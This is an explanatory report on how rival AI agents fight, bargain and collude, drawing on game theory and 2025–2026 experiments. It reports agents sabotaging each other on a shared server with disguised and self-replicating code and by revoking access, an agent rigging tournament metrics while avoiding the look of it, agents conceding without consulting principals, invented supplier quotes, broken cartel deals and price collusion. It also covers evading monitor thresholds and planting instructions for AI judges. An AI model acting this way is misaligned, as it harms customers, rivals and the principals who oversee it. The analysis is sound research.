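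Once the agents decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose, they protected their own work and attacked their rivals' work. They wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the other agents' programs. Some agents disguised their code as another agent's or as routine maintenance. Agents also locked rivals out of the server by disabling their accounts or removing their permissions. Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive and some of the code as self-replicating malware. The scripts probably made the fights harder to stop, because a script keeps attacking while the agent that wrote it is doing something else.

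Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- Force: one agent won by shutting the others out.
- Passivity: all the agents but one refused to go on.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to a solution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when the episode ended.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 out of 120. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved, with dozens unresolved for each model. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

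In many of the truces, the agents apologised in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes. They removed their malicious code and explained that their instructions conflicted. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worse because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents wanted.

The 98% truce rate overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it counts only how conflicts ended. In some episodes, an agent running on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 shut the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. On a company's live system, even an hour-long lockout could do damage. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can use force more quickly.

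In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament. They agreed to measure how well the application performed in each language and give the winner the codebase. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the codebase and abandoned their own instructions.

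### Which causes were at work

The fights started because no agent knew the others' instructions or, at first, that the others existed. Fearon's explanation also requires a reason to hide information, and the agents had little reason to hide their instructions. They could have left a note asking what was going on, and when they eventually did communicate, it often worked. Their failure to ask sooner looks more like poor reasoning, which Fearon leaves out because his theory is about rational parties. Poor reasoning would also explain why newer models settled their conflicts faster.

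The agents gained an incentive to mislead each other once the fighting had begun. Disguised code makes it harder for an agent to tell who is attacking it and how strong the attacker is. With three agents, one can also use disguised code to set the other two against each other.

Plain messages ended some of the fights, even though a false message is as easy to send as a true one. An agent gains little by lying about which language it has to use, and the others can check the claim against what it has been doing. A message about how easily it could shut them out would be less believable.

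The lockouts fit the first-strike problem closely. If the first agent to remove the others' access is sure to win, p_f is close to 1 and p_s is close to 0. Peace between two such agents then can't hold unless their combined losses from a fight would exceed the value of the whole prize. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned along these lines when it considered revoking the other agents' access. It worried that this could harm real colleagues, and weighed that risk against an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

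By this logic, the agent that struck first should have kept the server, but some Mythos agents gave it back. They must have valued something besides their assigned language, perhaps the others' work or a human's right to decide. If so, their restraint came from their values rather than a balance of power, and an agent with different values might have kept the server.

An agent that gives way protects the server but loses the backend. In the episodes that ended in passivity, whichever agent was still willing to continue got the backend.

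The backend was going to end up in one language, so the agents couldn't split the prize and used a tournament to decide who got it. A fair draw would have given each agent a one-in-three chance. If each of the three identical agents also had a one-in-three chance of winning a fight, and lost a tenth of the prize's value by fighting, then fighting was worth about 23% of the prize to each. The Go and TypeScript agents should then have refused any contest that gave them less than a 23% chance of winning. If Rust was almost certain to win on speed, they accepted a bad deal. Agents that agree to stop fighting still compete over the terms, and the agent that proposes the rules has an advantage.

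Two of the three agents also conceded without asking their principals. A principal who needed the backend in Go would be unhappy that his agent gave up that requirement because it lost a tournament.

Anthropic did not test shifts in power. The agents in each episode ran on the same model throughout, so none faced a rival that would soon become more powerful than it.

### Limits of the experiment

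Since the three agents were copies, each may have found it easy to guess what the others were thinking once it tried. A Mythos 5 agent facing a GPT agent might find this harder, and the truce rate could be much lower. The rate may also reflect training. A commenter on the forum LessWrong guessed that Anthropic had deliberately trained its models to cooperate. If that is right, the rate is weak evidence about models that were not trained this way.

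The clash was also artificial, because Anthropic chose three goals that could not all be met and let the agents work on one machine where they could shut each other out. Ordinary access rules would have prevented much of this. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar, recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring human approval for sensitive actions. In Fearon's terms, such limits make a first strike less effective.

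Finally, no principal was there to settle the conflicts, which probably made them last longer than they would inside a single company. Between companies, it is harder to guess what effect principals would have, since a principal might just as well tell its agent to keep fighting.

### GPT and Claude teams in games

Late in 2026, researchers from Olam Labs and the start-up investor Y Combinator had agents from different developers play against each other. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a Bed Wars match between ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents and ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents. In Bed Wars, a mode of the building game Minecraft, each team defends its own base and attacks the other's. The GPT team won six games to three, according to Xataka's *Pusieron a unos agentes de IA a jugar al Minecraft*. It also won six games to one in Mindustry,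 a strategy game.

The GPT agents attacked more, sent each other terse messages and wrote scripts to tear down important parts of the enemy's base. The Claude agents defended and wrote more formally. When a bug stopped the agents from breaking blocks, the GPT team found the cause and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. The researchers thought that in Mindustry the GPT agents acted like a hive, while the Claude agents had a leader but made decisions more democratically.

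Training may explain why agents act as a group. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach goals together.

The aggression does not seem to be a fixed trait, though. The same researchers asked 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft, with no rival team. Monsters killed 34 of them on the first night, and the rest became so cautious that they shut themselves in bunkers and ran short of food. At one point, four agents took 11 minutes to choose who would fertilise one block of wheat.

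There were too few games to tell which team was better. If two teams are evenly matched, one of them wins at least six of nine games about half the time, and at least six of seven about one time in eight. By contrast, *Agent Island* ranked 49 models over 999 games of cooperation, conflict and persuasion.

Results also change with the game. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) reports that, in a contest run by a YouTube channel, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.2 Astra six games to none in the fighting game Mortal Kombat II. In LLM Skirmish, an earlier series of one-on-one strategy games that models played by writing code, Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 games and finished ahead of GPT 5.2.

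Agents that judged their strength by such results could easily become overconfident. A GPT agent that knew only the Bed Wars results would think it had about a two in three chance of beating Claude, while a Claude agent that knew only the Mortal Kombat results would expect to win almost every time. With estimates so far apart, the two could not agree on a deal unless the total damage from fighting, counting both sides, came to at least about two thirds of the prize's value.

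The Mortal Kombat contest also produced a dispute over the rules. ChatGPT's referee program complained that Claude's code was suggesting moves, which only the model was allowed to choose, and Claude's referee agreed. The dispute ended quickly because the organiser had the authority to settle it, and did so by applying the stricter reading to both sides and restarting the finals.

These matches can't test how bargaining breaks down, because they are constant-sum games. A game world with an economy is a better model of the scenario. Playground.ru's *Проект RuneBench превратил сервер в полигон для нейросетей* describes a server running a 2004 version of the online game RuneScape, where hundreds of agents from rival developers gather and trade goods. In a separate test market, an agent running on Grok 4.6 took armour from other agents without paying and blamed a frozen script. The agents on the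 main server fought over the places where rare ore and monsters appear. Wood and fish were so easy to gather that they soon lost almost all their value.

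## How rival agents reach agreements and keep them

An agreement lasts if each side would lose more than it would gain by breaking it, or if an outside authority punishes whoever breaks it. A state could be that authority, although it may not notice a broken agreement for months. Mythos 5 agents ended nearly all their fights over the shared backend in a truce, but each episode lasted only four hours, so nobody knows whether the truces would have survived a month.

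### Repeated dealings

The two agents that share a booking service each get 3 if both limit their requests (cooperate) and 1 if both flood the service (defect). An agent that defects while the other cooperates gets 5. In a single encounter, each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the agents meet every week, however, each can adopt the rule of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever.

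If both follow this rule of permanent retaliation, an agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3 this week, a gain of 2, and 1 instead of 3 in every later week, a loss of 2 each time. The discount factor δ is the value of a payoff next week as a fraction of the same payoff this week. Valued from this week, the losses add up to 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, or 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain if δ is 0.5 or more.

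More generally, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to two thirds, because retaliation would be a weaker punishment.

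An agent may discount the future because its principal is impatient or because the dealings might end. If there is a 20% chance each week that the agents never meet again, the discount factor δ cannot be higher than 0.8. A known end date is worse for cooperation, because neither agent has a reason to cooperate in the last week, when no later week remains in which to retaliate. Since both will defect in the last week anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to sustain cooperation between language models, avoids this problem by determining at random after each round whether there will be another.

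Meeting the threshold does not guarantee cooperation. If each agent expects the other to defect forever, defecting is still the best reply. Under permanent retaliation, a single network fault that looks like a flood of requests would also end cooperation for good. With milder rules, such as copying the other side's last move, agents can recover from a mistake.

### Partners who change their names

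An agent can retaliate only against a partner it recognises. People find it hard to change their identity, but an AI agent can open a new account, or its principal can delete it and start a new copy.

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9 and agents cooperate with strangers at first. If everyone keeps the same name, an agent that defects gains 2 and later loses 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18, so it does better to cooperate. Now suppose there is a 50% chance each round that the partner returns under a new name. Retaliation continues into the next round only if the partner keeps its old name, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The later losses fall to 2 × 0.45/0.55, or about 1.6, which is less than the gain of 2, so the agent does better to defect. Cooperation can last only if the chance of a name change is no higher than about 44%.

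*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) also argues that because people can start and end AI agents at will, an agent may have no stable reputation to lose, and its promises may not be credible. *CoopEval* found that cooperation based on repeated interaction was fragile too, dropping sharply when the co-players varied.

Agents could respond by distrusting each stranger until it has behaved well for a while. A cheat that took a new name would then have to earn trust again, but every honest newcomer would face the same initial distrust.

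### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way for players to cooperate even in a single encounter. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program instead, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, or a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

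This works for software because a program can do exactly what its code specifies. A person can also promise to cooperate "if you do", but nobody can read their mind to check.

CliqueBot defects if the other program has even one extra blank line. DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation") is more robust. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No program can exploit it as long as the proof system never proves anything false.

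Critch, Dennis and Russell's *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. The reasoning seems circular, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, but it follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. A proof of it short enough for the copies to find would make them both cooperate, so the statement would be true if it were provable, and the theorem implies that it is provable.

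Intuition is a poor guide to how such programs behave. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") sounds friendlier than DupocBot, but two copies of it defect against each other. When CupodBot meets DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. The second result was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues proved it and checked the proof by computer. A developer who gave agents a rule that sounds generous could easily end up with agents that defect.

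Programs can also simulate each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. The chance of cooperating immediately prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. A program that always defects gets 5 against it with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. If ε is at most 0.5, this is no better than the 3 from cooperating.

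*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that programs of this kind correspond to strategies in repeated games, which is why the number 0.5 appears again. The probability 1 − ε corresponds to the discount factor, and copying a simulated move corresponds to retaliating in a later round.

Oesterheld shows that the simulating program and the proof-based ones can cooperate with each other, so rival developers would not need to agree on a design. They would still need to want cooperation, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

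### Whether real agents can read each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read such programs. They asked each model whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84% when the researchers had scrambled every name.

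That may be accurate enough to support cooperation. Suppose two agents that want to cooperate only with cooperators each misread the other 12% of the time, independently. They average about 2.9 each, while an agent that always defects averages about 1.5 against one of them. However, the strategies came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader. A rival could do so if it knew what kinds of code the models misread.

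Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and told some of the agents to use deception. The deceptive agents tried to mislead their opponents through their code, but did not do much better than them. After the first round, the programs relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on how the opponent had behaved. In the prisoner's dilemma, they ended up with simple rules of reciprocity, a return to the older method of relying on repeated dealings.

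An agent is much harder to read than a program it writes, because it runs on a neural network with billions of weights and nobody can yet work out from them what it will do in a new situation. Many developers also keep the weights secret. To make a commitment the other side can check, an agent can write a short program and give it control of what the agreement covers, such as a payment. The other side can read the program, but the program binds only what it controls, so the agent could still use another account to defeat the purpose of the deal.

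Cryptography can prove some facts about a model while its weights stay secret. *Sable* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to certain weights and later prove that they produced a given reply to a given prompt. In the *zkLLMPoT* (2026) protocol, a developer commits to a model before an auditor chooses a test, then proves the model's result, so the developer can't swap in a better-behaved model once it knows the test. Neither method can prove what the model will do in untested situations, which a partner in an agreement needs to know.

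Agents may not need complete transparency to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight programs only partial information about their opponents and had each cooperate when it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. More information generally made more cooperation possible, except in narrow ranges where the programs knew very little. The researchers see this as a warning as much as a hope, because the cooperating players in their application are AI systems that are supposed to check each other but agree not to. The same transparency would also help a cartel.

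### Commitments that make threats credible

An agent that can bind itself to a fair deal can also use that ability to extort an unfair one. Suppose A submits a program that cooperates 40% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. By giving in, B averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, more than the 1 it could get by resisting, while A averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. B can verify from the code that A will carry out the threat.

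An agent therefore has an incentive to commit first. If both submit this program at the same time, neither obeys the other, and both get 1.

Hammond and colleagues point out that a believable promise can help an extortionist as much as a believable threat. A dental practice has little reason to pay a ransom for its patient files if it doubts it will get them back. If the attacker's agent could prove it would restore the files once paid, more victims would pay and the crime would become more profitable.

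A threat is also more believable if no human can call it off, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an agent. Doing so is most dangerous when the threat depends on a warning system that can be wrong, as on a nuclear submarine.

The victim could commit never to pay. This works if the extortionist learns of the commitment in time and has not already bound itself to carry out the threat. If it is already bound, the victim suffers the full damage.

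*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) instead accepts that threats will happen and tries to make them less harmful. The practice could give its agent a second goal, such as protecting a worthless dummy file, and have it respond to threats against the file exactly as it would to threats against the patient records. An extortionist can then get just as much by threatening the dummy file. If the bargaining fails and the extortionist carries out that threat, the practice loses nothing of value.

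A surrogate goal, unlike a refusal to pay, leaves the extortionist no worse off, so the extortionist has no reason to resist the change. But it must believe that the agent will pay to save a worthless file. If it doubts this, it will threaten the patient records instead, and that doubt is reasonable because the practice's owners would be tempted to overrule the agent. Making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the real records would encourage extortionists to target the worthless file.

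### Contracts and mediators in experiments

Agents that can't bind themselves may still cooperate if somebody else enforces the deal. In *CoopEval*, six language models played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. With nothing added to encourage cooperation, all six defected throughout. Tewolde and colleagues then compared repetition, public records of past behaviour, contracts and mediators, and found that contracts and mediators worked best.

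A contract changes the payoffs by moving money between the players. Suppose the two agents at the booking service agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay it 3. The table becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 3 by cooperating whatever B does, and only 2 or 1 by defecting. The dilemma is gone.

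A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that hands over its decision. It announces in advance that it will cooperate if both agents use it and defect if only one does. If B uses the mediator, A gets 3 by using it too and at most 1 by acting on its own. An agent that uses the mediator also can't be exploited, because the mediator defects if the other agent doesn't use it.

In theory, all four methods can support any outcome that every player prefers to the original equilibrium. Some worked much better than others, which shows that language models do not automatically find the equilibria that theorists do. The models mostly justified their choices at least partly by self-interest, so the cooperation did not depend on kindness. Cooperation also increased when the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful players became more common.

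*CoopEval* supplied the types of contract, whereas Wyse and colleagues let agents negotiate specific terms in CT-Bench, a two-player board game. To enter a red or blue square, a player must give up a chip of that colour, but one player starts with no blue chips and the other with no red ones. On three quarters of the boards, at least one player therefore cannot reach the goal without the other's help. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. In one version, players can promise to cover each other's later moves with their own chips and then break the promise, so a player who helps first may get nothing in return.

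Wyse and colleagues tested three kinds of contract. The first specified chip transfers in code, and the game carried them out automatically. The second was written in ordinary language, and a separate model judged which moves it covered. The third divided the points at the end of the game. Across 80 boards and six models, they found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Without contracts, the agents did poorly when one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. A contract that shares points can fix this, because the player who needs help can give the helper some of the points it wins.

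Each model in CT-Bench played only against a copy of itself, so the results may not carry over to agents from rival developers. Enforcement was also perfect in both studies. The game collected every payment due or, under CT-Bench's chip contracts, gave a score of zero to any player who couldn't pay. Agents could not evade enforcement by hiding assets or moving to another jurisdiction.

Agreements can also develop without such help. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation by Dai and colleagues in which agents first treated one another purely as competitors, then gradually learned to cooperate and formed a kind of social contract.

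### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining over real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with a budget of $100, and the agents traded in a Slack channel without being able to consult the employees. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

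Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees did not know about this difference until the end.

Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than Haiku. Employees completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

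The employees did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to Opus about one time in six.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. A principal who wants better terms would therefore probably gain more from paying for a better model than from rewording the instructions. A principal who keeps getting poor terms without noticing has no reason to object, so peace may hold on terms he would reject if he understood them.

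The participants in this friendly market were colleagues who had volunteered, and at least one asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted people to think he was nice. Project Deal shows that agents can reach agreements, but it provides little evidence about whether they would keep them. Anthropic had promised that the exchanges would take place, and anyone who failed to bring the snowboard would have had to face the buyer at work. Even in this setting, one agent falsely told another that it had been busy moving into a new home.

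### Names, records and deposits

Agents that represent strangers will need something to replace the office. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would give every agent in a market a permanent cryptographic identifier linked to the verified legal identity of its owner. Agents created by other agents would need one too. If this stopped agents from changing their names, the effective discount factor in the earlier example would rise from 0.45 back to 0.9.

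Registration would not stop an owner from setting up several companies and registering agents under each. Someone running an agent privately on an open-weight model might not register it at all. Registered agents could refuse to deal with an unregistered one, but this would only matter if it needed something from them.

Identifiers make it possible to keep records of past behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to quickly block any agent that breaks trust and to freeze its assets. But an agent that defects against a known cheat looks like a cheat itself unless the record also shows whom it was dealing with. Records are also tied to an identifier, and the owner can replace the model behind it. A cryptographic proof of which weights produced a reply would at least reveal the change.

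A deposit gives an agent something to lose from the first day. Before taking on a risky task, the agent would pay a sum into escrow, where a third party holds it. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent, the money would go to the victim or an insurance pool. In the example where partners change their names half the time, cheating gains an agent 2 and loses it about 1.6 later, so a deposit of about 0.4 would be enough to deter it.

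The deposit has to be larger if cheating often goes undetected. If the overseer catches only half of the cheats, the deposit has to double to 0.8. For tasks where an agent could do serious damage, the required deposit could be more than a small entity can afford, so only the agents of rich principals would get the work. Honest agents would also lose money whenever the overseer wrongly concluded that they had cheated.

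### Judges, courts and insurers

A program can check whether a payment has arrived but not whether a translation is any good. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that AI judges decide whether an agent has fulfilled its contract, and that a program then release or withhold the money. Wyse and colleagues report that their AI judge was highly accurate, but it only had to decide who had agreed to pay for which square of a small board.

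A judge in a real dispute would face parties that want to mislead it. An agent could hide instructions to the judge in the work it delivers, or practise on a copy of the judge's model until it finds an argument that works. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger and want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly. Human arbitrators would be harder to practise on, but they could not keep up with agents that make thousands of small contracts a day.

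Liability gives owners a reason to prevent harm. When many agents contribute to a loss, it can be very hard to work out which ones caused it. Company law offers a precedent, because a court can hold a firm responsible without deciding which employee was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for groups of agents. But agents with rival owners don't belong to one firm, so the law would first have to define which agents belong to the group.

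To sue, a victim also has to know that it has been harmed, and the breaches of 2026 showed that organisations often do not notice when an agent has been in their systems. Even when the victim does know, an owner with few assets has little to fear from a lawsuit. Compulsory insurance would partly solve this problem, since the insurer would pay the victim and could refuse to cover badly controlled agents. But insurers need a history of claims to set their prices, and undetected harms do not produce claims.

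### The four layers of *Distributional AGI Safety*

Tomašev and colleagues combine these measures into a four-layer scheme. They designed it mainly for the possibility of patchwork AGI, but most of it would be just as useful among agents that remain limited.

Market design is the first layer and includes the identifiers, records, deposits and contracts. The market would be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and agents would reach the outside only through monitored gateways. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity became dangerously fast. Agents would also pay for the costs they impose on others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee.

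The insulation conflicts with the market's purpose, because a market that cannot affect the outside world is of little use. Every opening that makes it useful is also a way for harm to get out, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. The rules could also drive agents away if they can do the same business on the open internet without fees, deposits or delays, and the agents the rules were meant for would probably be the most eager to leave.

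The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent. To enter the market, an agent would have to resist manipulation, run in its own restricted environment and stop when an authorised person tells it to. These safeguards cost money and take time, so agents that have them could lose business to agents without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let agents holding them charge more. This works only if customers will pay extra for safety, though much of the benefit goes to other people.

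The third layer is monitoring. Software would watch for signs such as one group of agents hoarding computing power, and independent human overseers would have the authority to step in. An agent that knew the threshold for an alarm could stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues want thresholds that are hidden and change. An agent could still find them by trial and error, especially if it could test them with disposable identities. Human overseers might also face far more transactions than they could review.

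The fourth layer is outside regulation, which covers liability, insurance, technical standards, limits on concentrated power and agreements between countries. All of this requires some central infrastructure, and whoever controls it controls the market. An agent that took over the identity registry could lock out its rivals by cancelling their identifiers. This would recreate the first-strike problem from the shared server on a much larger scale.

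The case for four layers is that none has to be perfect. If each misses one attack in ten and the misses are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. Tomašev and colleagues say this depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If the same AI model judged contracts, certified agents and watched for alarms, one trick that fooled it could defeat several layers at once.

Most of the scheme does not exist yet, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Its parts have precedents in finance and company law, but no experiment has shown that they work together when capable agents try to get around them.

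### The 2026 governance memo

Policy proposals have started to move in the same direction. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a 2026 memo, came out of a workshop in Paris that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. It recommends action in five areas:

- Identify: create standard agent identifiers and registries of models, so that investigators can trace an action to those responsible.
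- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they fight, collude or fall for manipulation.
- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which AI systems act.
- Report: set up ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and procurement standards to reward responsible behaviour.

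Like Tomašev and colleagues, the memo recommends continuous tests of whole groups of agents inside the market. An agent that behaves well alone may still sabotage a rival, as the Claude agents did when they shared a backend, and only a test with other agents would reveal this. However, nobody can test every combination of agents that might meet.

Reporting would help victims who have not noticed a breach, but it depends on developers disclosing incidents that embarrass them. Google did not voluntarily tell the public about the Gemini breaches, and a voluntary system would probably miss many of the most important cases.

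The memo also has to be turned into tasks for particular organisations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*, a seminar that follows up the 40-person workshop, covers who is best placed to carry out each of the five actions. Procurement standards may be the quickest to introduce, because a government can set conditions for the agents it buys without passing a law. They would not affect agents whose owners don't sell to governments.

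## How agents combine against outsiders

Two competing agents can still both gain at someone else's expense. Hotels in the same town compete for guests, for example, but each earns more if none cuts its prices, and the guests pay the difference. Such a deal can be easier to reach than a truce over a shared server, because neither side has to give anything up to the other. The outsiders it harms have no say in it and may never learn of it. Repeated dealings and enforceable contracts, which help agents keep honest agreements, also help them collude.

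### When a price cartel holds

Suppose n sellers each buy a product for 10 a unit and sell it to customers who always choose the cheapest seller, or split evenly between the cheapest sellers if there is a tie. The customers buy 120 units a round at any price up to 15. If there were only one round, the sellers would undercut each other until the price fell to 10. If they all charge 15, their total profit is 5 × 120 = 600 a round, or 200 each if there are three sellers.

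A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 takes the whole market and earns almost 600 in that round. If the others retaliate by selling at cost forever, it earns nothing afterwards. It therefore gains 400 once and loses 200 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, the losses add up to 200δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 400 if δ is two thirds or more. For any number of equal sellers, the cartel can hold if

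δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

This is the earlier condition for permanent retaliation, with the whole market's profit as the reward for defecting, a 1/n share as the reward for cooperating, and nothing after the cartel collapses. With eight sellers, each would get only 75, so a cheat would gain 525 once and lose 75 in each later round, and the threshold rises to 0.875. Agreeing on a lower price would not make the cartel more stable, because it reduces the gain from cheating and the later losses in the same proportion.

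A cartel is harder to sustain when its members are slow to notice cheating. If a cheat can sell for two rounds before the others react, δ² has to be at least 1 − 1/n, which raises the threshold for δ to about 0.82 for three sellers and 0.94 for eight. Public price lists help customers compare offers, but they also help a cartel catch cheats. Software makes collusion easier by shortening the rounds. When a seller changes its prices every hour, the next hour's profit is worth almost as much as this hour's, so δ is close to 1 and even eight sellers can meet the condition.

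Sellers that meet the condition must still settle on the same high price and expect retaliation if they abandon it. Settling on a price is harder if their costs differ, because each seller then prefers a different one. Even if they succeed, a newcomer can undercut them all.

### From simple pricing programs to Claude

Economists found signs of this problem before language models could run a shop. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning programs in a simulated market learned, without exchanging messages, to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival did the same, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that agents running on GPT-4 also set high prices, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in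 the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. Margins at the German petrol stations rose after they adopted pricing algorithms, which suggests that the effect also occurs outside simulations.

Anthropic ran a newer version of the experiment in 2026. Between three and eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

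The researchers then removed all direct channels. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, which may be right, but matching alone doesn't prove it. Sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price, close to cost, if they competed fiercely. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched price stood above the wholesale price, which would settle the matter. It also doesn't compare small groups with large ones, so we can't tell whether eight agents found it harder to collude than three, as the theory predicts.

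### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that evaluates AI agents, created a longer test. In the basic version, as TechFeed describes it, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers over 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and is scored only on its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines in the same place and can email each other, trade and send money.

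According to a description quoted by Futurism, sharing a location "leads to price wars". Claude Opus 4.6 avoided a price war by organising a cartel. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6's competitors ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5, and that it told one of them it was already coordinating with another. So it recruited agents from other developers, even though they had reason to want its business to fail. Opus 4.6 also deceived a supplier without the other agents' help, claiming that other distributors had quoted much lower prices. Andon Labs found that it had made up these quotes.

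A round in July 2026 showed how fragile such a cartel can be. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, each ran a vending machine. They knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models, because all three had human pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete on a busy street. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

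If customers always chose the cheapest machine, the one-cent cut would have lowered Sol's margin from 65 to 64 cents and tripled its sales. Sol's promise should have made the others complacent if they believed it and suspicious if they didn't. For a seller that is sure to sell its whole stock at $2.15, the only benefit of charging a cent less is selling out sooner.

Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. This doesn't show that Sol gained from the betrayal, because many other decisions affected the results of the year's trading. Opus 5 had averaged about $11,200 when it ran the business without rivals, so the attempts to collude probably did not restore monopoly profits.

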